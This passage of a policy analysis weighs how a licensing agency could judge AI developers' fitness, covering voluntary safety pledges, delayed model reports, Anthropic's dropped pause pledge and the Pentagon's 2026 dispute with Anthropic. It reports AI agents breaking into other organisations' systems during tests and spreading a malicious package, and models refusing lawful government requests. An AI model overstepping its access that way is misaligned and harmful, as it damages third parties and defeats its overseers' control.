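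Sixteen companies, now including xAI, signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is more precise than the first set. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable, and if the company could not keep the risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would also explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models. But every company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach if it published its reasons.

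Most recently, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the nonbinding White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control, under which each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

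An outsider can check whether a board committee exists and whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether controls are "robust" without a standard. The accord's wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also includes a potentially much stricter commitment to controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." If that promise is read literally, a single intrusion would break it, but a company could answer that it had promised to have controls and that it had them.

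### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check so far of the first set of promises. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats, and scores all 16 signatories using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

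The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. Every company had reported what its models could do, and such reporting also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

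Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three indicators in their table but is among the 11 companies with none in their text. The error hardly affects the overall results, but an agency using such a score against a company would have to check it line by line.

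More seriously, a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from promising to publish reports, the companies had not agreed to make such evidence public, and detailed descriptions of security measures can help thieves. Full marks can also be uninformative. Eight companies scored perfectly on labeling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for good steps that other conduct contradicted. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

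Small differences between companies' scores mean little because the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. Google satisfied only three more indicators than Meta. In a fitness test, the scores are most useful for identifying questions to ask a company. Meta's zero on weight security, for example, is a reason to ask how it guards its unreleased models, but it would be a weak basis for refusing the company a license.

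The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a newer scoring, but it measures the quality of companies' safety practices, so a company could keep every promise and still get a low grade. Seven reviewers, who each chose their own weights, graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI failed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, several reviewers share its concerns, and xAI did not answer its survey.

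The reviewers observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anyone can check this against the companies' published policies.

### Google's late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published no model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. The 2023 promise to publish reports seems to have covered the model, since Google itself claimed that it was ahead of its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken that promise and those it made at Seoul.

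*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, gives the fullest timeline. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". On 9 April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the British government's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing the model. Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, but it did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to external testers without naming them.

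In an open letter published by PauseAI that August, 60 British legislators called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the institute and other outside testers, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

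The reply left out when the institute did its testing. Google confirmed to TIME that it had not given the institute access before the release. This was not in itself a breach, because the Seoul text does not require government testing before a release, and Google told the truth about the timing when asked. But most readers of its statement would have assumed that the checks came first, and an agency would want a complete statement without having to ask a follow-up question.

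The card's late publication is harder to call a breach than the letter suggests, because neither set of promises includes a publication deadline. Even PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. PauseAI has a stronger case on the promise to explain how governments take part, because Google did not name the institute until more than four months after Fortune first asked.

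The "experimental" label is the weakest part of Google's defense. Anyone could use the model, and a safety report is much less useful after the model is released. The legislators asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, which would have removed the excuse.

Google was not the first developer to delay giving the institute access. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed at an earlier summit to testing before release had not yet given the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. A failure shared by most of an industry is weaker evidence about any one company's character, but it is a good argument against relying on voluntary access.

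### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets the safeguards a model needs according to the dangers it poses. The company had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. METR (2025) reviewed other developers' safety policies and found similar pledges to halt development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

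Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a detailed framework that includes outside audits, but urges it to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

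Anthropic announced the change and published the new text, so nobody who read it could still be relying on the old pledge. The change can also be reasonably defended, because if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But that argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic presented the pledge as a constraint on itself. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, which is usually when competitors are close.

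The new policy may also conflict with the commitment Anthropic signed at Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The commitment makes no exception for a company with a close competitor. Anthropic could cite the clause that lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and it did explain. But if that clause let a company continue past its own thresholds, the promise would be worthless, so it is more natural to read it as letting a company change how it keeps risks within the limits without abandoning them.

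No one has shown that Anthropic's models had reached the point where the old policy would have required a pause. An agency could find out by reading the company's internal risk assessments from the months before February 2026. If those assessments showed that a pause was approaching, the policy change would look like a way to avoid keeping a promise. Otherwise, it would look more like an ordinary change of policy.

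### xAI's framework and Grok

xAI had to publish a safety framework by February 2025 under the Seoul commitments. It met the date with a draft covering only future models that it was not yet developing, and said that it would publish a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May without a new version, as the Midas Project pointed out. The finished framework appeared on 20 August. Meanwhile, in July, xAI had released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published one on the same day as the framework, six weeks after the release. Google's delay had been about half as long.

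The contents of xAI's framework matter more than its date. At Seoul, the companies had promised to deploy a model only if they judged its remaining risks to be below their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to its release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had not answered the institute's questions, so the reviewers may have missed internal procedures. A licensing agency could require answers and ask xAI to show how it applied the thresholds to a recent release.

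Grok's most visible harm came around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X used it to create sexualized images of real women and, in some cases, children. Authorities in Britain and California opened investigations, and X restricted the feature. The opening of an investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the episode did not necessarily breach a framework meant for catastrophic risks. But it is relevant to whether xAI tests for foreseeable misuse before a release. This misuse was among the easiest to foresee because other image generators had already had the same problem.

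### Meta's account of its own compliance

Meta said it had fulfilled the 2023 commitment on information sharing by publicly releasing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues rejected that claim because they already gave credit for public material under the commitment on reporting, and they thought that sharing information with governments and other companies required more. Meta still earned three of the four points for this commitment on other grounds, missing only the one for sharing information with the government.

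The researchers' reading is better, because otherwise two of the eight commitments would largely duplicate each other. But the companies had agreed only to "work toward" information sharing, so Meta's reading was not absurd. Meta also said what it was relying on, so anyone could look at the evidence and disagree. If Meta had told an agency only that it complied, without giving a reason, the claim would have been more misleading and harder to challenge.

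More important for licensing, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI told its former employees that it would not enforce similar terms, and an agency would have good reason to require the same of Meta before granting a license.

### Which broken promises bear on fitness

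The most serious kind of failure is for a company to stop keeping a promise while letting others believe it still does. This misleads people as well as letting them down, and it gives an agency reason to doubt everything else it cannot check. None of the four episodes clearly fits this description. Google came closest when it did not say whether the British institute had tested Gemini, but it declined to answer a journalist rather than giving a false answer.

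Keeping a promise late is weaker evidence against a developer than breaking it. How much weaker depends largely on whether the delay mattered, whether it recurred, and what the company said about it. A report published 22 days after a release may mean the product team was in a hurry. xAI missed its own deadline for publishing its framework and then released Grok 4 without a report, which looks more like giving such documents low priority. Either company could quickly improve its record by publishing its next few reports on the day of release, and an agency could check that without investigating motives.

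The weight of an openly revised promise depends on why the agency is looking at the record. Anthropic's announcement counts slightly in the company's favor if the agency wants to know whether it can believe the company, but against it if the agency is trying to predict conduct under competitive pressure, since the company has said that it might continue where it once promised to stop. That risk is a reason to write the safeguard into the license, where the company cannot revise it alone, rather than to refuse the license.

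A promise too vague to test should not count against a company or in its favor. Otherwise a developer could build a good record by promising to protect children and empower its safety teams. Officials who want to use a vague promise should first agree with the company on what it means, then judge what the company does from then on.

The Seoul commitments deserve more weight than promises a company writes for itself, because all 16 companies accepted the same text in front of two governments. In that respect they resemble the industry codes that can count against a British financial firm if it "flouted or ignored" them. Google did neither, since it did publish its report, though late and in stages. If the reviewers' account of xAI's thresholds is right, xAI came closer to ignoring the commitments, because it produced the document but left out what was supposed to make it work.

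### How they disclosed their agents' intrusions

Three of the four companies also acknowledged in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models had breached three organizations in misconfigured tests going back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta spoke in August about an intrusion by its agents. Google confirmed an incident from May in September, and only after a press report.

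Incident counts are a misleading way to compare Anthropic with Google. They make Anthropic look worse, but Anthropic volunteered its incidents, and Google's single confirmed case does not show how many others Google looked for. The time from intrusion to announcement does not distinguish the companies well either. Anthropic's earliest incident was at least three months old when Anthropic published, as was Google's when Google confirmed the report.

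When each company learned what had happened is more important. If Google knew about its incident in May, it stayed silent through the weeks in July when OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing theirs and governments were asking whether other developers had similar problems. If Google found the incident in a review shortly before the press report, its delay was short and it may have been preparing to disclose. Checking internal security records would settle this in a day.

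Public announcements are also a poor substitute for telling the victim. A company may have good reasons to warn the victim at once but delay publication until it has fixed the weakness. An agency should therefore ask separately when the company told the victim, officials, and the public. A developer that told the victim within two days and the public after three months would have behaved better than one that published after a month without warning anyone first.

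Even Anthropic's disclosure is limited evidence of how it would behave without outside pressure. Once OpenAI had admitted its attack, every developer could expect questions about its own tests, and disclosing early was plainly better than waiting for a leak. The disclosure still has some value as evidence, because Meta and Google faced the same pressure and Anthropic published first.

### Would penalties teach companies to promise nothing?

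The main objection to counting broken promises is that a company can avoid breaking any by making none. xAI has no record under the 2023 commitments because it never signed them. A developer that kept most of its many promises could look worse than one that promised nothing and did less.

Suppose a company expects a promise to bring it goodwill worth $10 million, but thinks it has a 20 percent chance of breaking that promise. If breaking it would cost $100 million in license delays, the expected cost is $20 million, so the company will not make the promise. Companies could also respond by promising less. The four developers that weakened their pause pledges were all facing new legal duties in California and Europe, which fits this objection. However, some of them blamed competition instead, and the timing alone cannot show which explanation is right.

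One reply is to count only deception. In the example, if only one broken promise in ten involved concealment, the expected cost would fall to $2 million and the promise would be worth making. The company could also avoid that risk by announcing that it had failed. But under this rule, a company could withdraw a promise without penalty as soon as it became inconvenient. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause would not have affected its license. The public would at least know that the pledge was gone, and officials could decide whether to impose it themselves.

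An agency could also give credit for promises kept, so that a company that makes no promises no longer has the best record. Officials might inspect a company that keeps its promises less often or process its applications faster. But companies would then promise what they were going to do anyway. All 16 signatories in the study by Wang and colleagues reported their models' capabilities, and rewarding them for it would achieve nothing. Credit makes sense only for promises that require a company to do more than it already planned and that an outsider can verify. Anthropic has made verification easier by listing its commitments on a public page beside the steps it says it has taken to meet each one.

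The third reply is to make the promises mandatory, so that a company gains nothing by declining to sign. The companies have accepted this in principle. In 2023 they intended their commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the 2026 accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A legal duty to publish a safety report on the day of release would have applied to both Google and xAI, whatever either had signed, and a late report would have been a clear violation.

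California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, which gives them a reason to write ones that are easy to meet. The Future of Life Institute found that five American developers had expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds and clear rules about who decides. To prevent this, the law has to set minimum content for the frameworks as well as require developers to comply with them.

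Legislators can already require deadlines, incident reports, outside testing and protection for employees who speak to officials. Specifying when a company must stop training a model would be much harder, because researchers do not agree on which test results should trigger a pause. So some of the most important safeguards will probably remain voluntary for a while. For those, the best rule is to count only deception against a company, since it can then promise something ambitious and admit later that it could not deliver.

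## The United States government's restrictions on Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the United States government restricted Anthropic without a licensing statute or any published test of fitness. In March the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) excluded the company from its supply chain, partly because officials said they could not trust it. In June the Commerce Department imposed controls that took two of Anthropic's models out of public use for almost three weeks. Two courts have ruled on the March exclusion under different statutes and reached opposite results.

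The table sets these measures beside a third case from June, in which OpenAI limited a release because the government asked it to.

| Measure | Legal power | Main concern | Chance to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products, 27 February | None cited | Conduct | None |
| Ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic, 27 February | None, as the government conceded | Conduct | None |
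| First designation as a supply chain risk, 3 March | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Conduct and possible tampering | Appeal to the department afterwards, then a district court |
| Second designation, 3 March | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Conduct and limits built into the model | Reconsideration afterwards, then an appeals court |
| Controls on the Mythos and Fable models, 12 June | Export controls | Apparently capabilities | None reported |
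| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 26 June | None; a request | Apparently capabilities | Talks with officials |

### The contract dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history, most of it undisputed. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits did not worry the Pentagon at first, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

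That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the demand applied to other AI companies too.

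On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on the 26th. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

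The formal decision followed on 3 March, when Hegseth signed the designations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, had completed a four-page risk memo the day before. Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief that it received the written determination behind the second designation on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### The security case

Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed its limits. He argued that the department would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. In his account, the risk grew as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, and became hostile in the press while private talks continued, and then as its leaders questioned the use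 of Claude during active military operations.

He explained two of these points in later declarations. Anthropic had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The questioning was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

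The first point is serious because a commander has to know that a system will work, and a model that refuses a lawful order is unreliable whatever its reason. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, stresses the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. The worry had some basis in practice, because in 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

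All this is a good reason to buy from someone else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer accepted this at the appeal hearing in May, saying the government could stop buying the model without a declaration that damaged the company's reputation. The security case is a much weaker justification for the February announcements, which covered agencies with no role in national security and private business unrelated to the military.

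### The California ruling on retaliation and procedure

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the February announcements and the first designation, but her order (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims but rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

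In assessing retaliation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and whether the government would have taken them anyway. The government replied that refusing the terms without public criticism would have created the same risk. Amodei both refused the terms and criticized them in his statement of 26 February, so timing alone cannot show which prompted the measures. Michael's memo is better evidence because it lists Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation. The government's other actions are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and in April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

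Lin also found the procedure unlawful. She held that, unless there is real urgency, the government must notify a domestic company before labeling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence, and let it reply at least in writing. A reply could have corrected the memo's main error. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government later dropped its claim to the contrary and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

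Finally, Lin held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The section concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she read it as referring to covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the only concern specific to Anthropic was whether officials could trust the company.

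Officials applying a fitness test also judge whether they can trust a company, so this part of the ruling matters for licensing. Lin objected that the Pentagon had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. She did not say that a government may never act on distrust. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "duplicity", the charge that would matter most in a fitness test, but Lin described its insistence on the limits as forthright. RKO and Ranbaxy withheld or falsified facts, while Anthropic told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. None of the government's quoted reasons involved a broken promise, although a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum.

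### The appeals court's different answer

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control of military purchasing during an active conflict. MeriTalk reports that they also saw no proof that the dispute had chilled Anthropic's speech while the case was pending. Lin had asked whether such measures would silence a company of ordinary firmness, a test that a company can meet even if it keeps speaking.

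The Pentagon reaffirmed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in June. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that Anthropic complained the government should have told it sooner. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but it said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply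 Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Like the FDA's policy on unreliable data, the majority's approach requires no proof of intent. But the FDA's restriction on Ranbaxy covered only one plant's data, while the Pentagon excluded all of Anthropic's products from its work. The majority's reading could also apply well beyond this case, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

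The two rulings are easy to reconcile on the statutes, because the definitions differ, and the appeals court majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. One difference is that Lin considered the designation together with the public attacks and the ban on private dealings, while the appeals court reviewed only the designation under the 2018 act.

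That act normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth invoked an urgent national security interest to act at once. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's rehearing request quotes the majority as calling any procedural failures harmless, because earlier notice "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. A licensing statute should not adopt that reasoning, because a company most needs a hearing when officials have already made up their minds, and the reasoning would excuse them from giving one.

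On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree to rehear the case. For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may use it.

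### Export controls and the delay of GPT-5.6

The June measures began with concern about what Mythos could do. Anthropic had announced in April that the model had powerful cybersecurity abilities, which could also help hackers. Trump's executive order of 2 June called for the voluntary framework and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The disclaimer, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, limits only how officials may read one section of the order and does not stop them from using powers they have under other laws.

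On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls normally restrict transfers to foreigners, but these forced Anthropic to withdraw both models for everyone. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, so it ended around the start of July.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, does not identify the legal provision that Commerce used. Most of the department's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. If Commerce relied on that Act, Anthropic could still have argued that the controls violated the Constitution, but it could not have used most of the other arguments it made in California.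 Either way, a full appeal would have taken longer than three weeks.

The government restricted particular models after warnings about hacking, so the controls apparently concerned the models' capabilities more than Anthropic's conduct. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. However, the government imposed them while it was fighting the company in two courts. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether officials would have treated an equally capable model from another developer the same way.

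The closest comparison is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The 12-day delay weakens the claim that officials singled out Anthropic in June. But the government only made a request of OpenAI, before its release, whereas it sent Anthropic a legal order after release. Prior consultation does not clearly explain the difference, because OpenAI had shown officials the model in advance and Anthropic had also briefed senior officials before it first let outsiders use Mythos.

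The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. The Center is right that OpenAI waited for permission, but the permission was for a model, and the Center does not say that OpenAI's record played a role in the decision. The process also lacked the features that let an applicant challenge a licensing decision, such as published standards and written reasons. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

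### The danger of political misuse

Opponents of a fitness test can cite Anthropic's treatment as evidence that officials would use one against companies they dislike. Judgments of integrity are easier to manipulate than test results, and every developer has something in its record that an official could use. Suppose a statute lists five broad kinds of misconduct, and each developer independently has a 30 percent chance of having committed each kind. About 83 percent of developers would then have committed at least one. An official reviewing eight developers could expect to find a true ground for refusing six or seven, and could choose which to pursue.

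A licensing requirement would also give a hostile official more power than the Pentagon had. Anthropic estimated that the February and March measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but it could still sell to customers outside the government's reach. Refusing Anthropic a license would stop its main business. This is another reason to attach conditions to a license rather than refuse it, although officials could misuse conditions too.

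The lack of a fitness test did not protect Anthropic, because officials acted on their distrust through social media posts and supply chain statutes. A licensing statute could make such judgments harder to abuse if its safeguards were stronger than those in the laws the Pentagon used.

### Safeguards a statute could add

The statute should list the grounds for refusal, such as false statements to officials or concealed incidents. It should also exclude criticism of the government, lobbying, lawsuits, and refusal to sell to a particular agency. These exclusions are important because the D.C. Circuit's reading of "otherwise manipulate" shows how broadly a court can read a general term. Because a list alone would not prevent selective refusals, the agency should also have to publish its decisions and explain any difference in how it treats similar conduct. RKO defeated one ground for refusal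 partly because the FCC had already excused much the same conduct in another case.

Written reasons help only if they refer to evidence. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he had repeated the statute's wording without analysis. Courts should also disregard reasons that officials add later. In the lawsuit, the government cited an internal memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon of lying, but the press published the memo on 4 March, the day after the designation. The official who assesses a company should have no other business with it. Michael wrote the risk memo while he was negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different under secretary.

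The agency should show the company its evidence before deciding. Secrecy would not have prevented this in Anthropic's case, since the government later filed its entire record on the court's public docket. If another case involved classified material, a lawyer with a security clearance could review it for the company. In a real emergency, the agency could act first, but it should then have to disclose its evidence within days.

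An independent appeal protects a company only if the judges can act quickly and can question the agency's facts, as Britain's Upper Tribunal can. In the Anthropic cases, Lin suspended the first designation 17 days after the company sued, but the second remained in force for more than six months before the appeals court ruled on it. A statute could let a developer keep offering its existing models during an appeal unless the agency persuades a judge that they pose a specific danger.

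Anthropic has proposed something similar for individual models. Under a draft bill it circulated in October, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval. The Straits Times reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which has its own provision for emergency orders. Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power to block its models. Requiring a judge's approval would still be useful, because officials would have to show their evidence to someone outside the administration before stopping a release.

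## What evidence a supervisor could use

To defend a license refusal in court, officials would need evidence that stands up to questioning. From roughly strongest to weakest, they could use court and agency findings, sworn testimony, a company's admissions, incident reports required by law, independent audits, disclosures by employees, and reports by journalists or campaigners. This order is only a starting point, because a lower-ranked source can sometimes provide better evidence. For example, Vox published OpenAI's exit terms with Altman's signature on them, and those documents are better proof of the terms than anyone's sworn recollection.

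### Findings, testimony and admissions

A finding proves the facts that a court or agency had to decide, and anyone can usually read it, but a supervisor could read too much into it. The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI decided only that he had sued too late. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk without hearing the company first, and the appeals court upheld the designation without finding bad intent. A licensing agency should rely on the facts that an earlier body established and ignore the label that body applied. It should also give a finding less weight if the company had no chance to answer.

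Sworn testimony can prove what someone saw or heard inside a company. Anyone can read the transcript of a public trial, but an agency needs its own power to summon witnesses if it wants to ask further questions. It will probably want to, because lawyers choose their questions to win a particular case. Musk's lawyers, for example, were trying to prove the betrayal of a charity, while a licensing official would want to know what OpenAI told the government bodies that test its models.

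A company's admission is usually reliable, but the company decides what to count. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control depends on how it defined the term, and a developer with a narrower definition could honestly report far fewer. Officials can compare applicants only if all of them answer the same question, so the application form should define terms such as "loss of control".

### The records that new laws create

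Until 2026 American developers largely chose which safety information to publish. That changed with California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

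*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these companies to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part by the time they release a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law.

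For a fitness test, the most useful part of SB 53 is its ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages it. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators added this exception while narrowing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A court might therefore find a violation without deciding whether the developer was dishonest or only unreasonable, and a licensing agency would need to know which. The ban also does not cover many relevant statements, such as Altman's answer to senators about his equity, which had nothing to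 do with catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, including the ban on misleading statements.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred |
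| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois duties start in stages (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York left out California's whistleblower protections (DLA Piper, 2026) and cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The reduced penalties are small for companies with billions in revenue. The findings could matter more than the fines if a licensing agency later relied on them.

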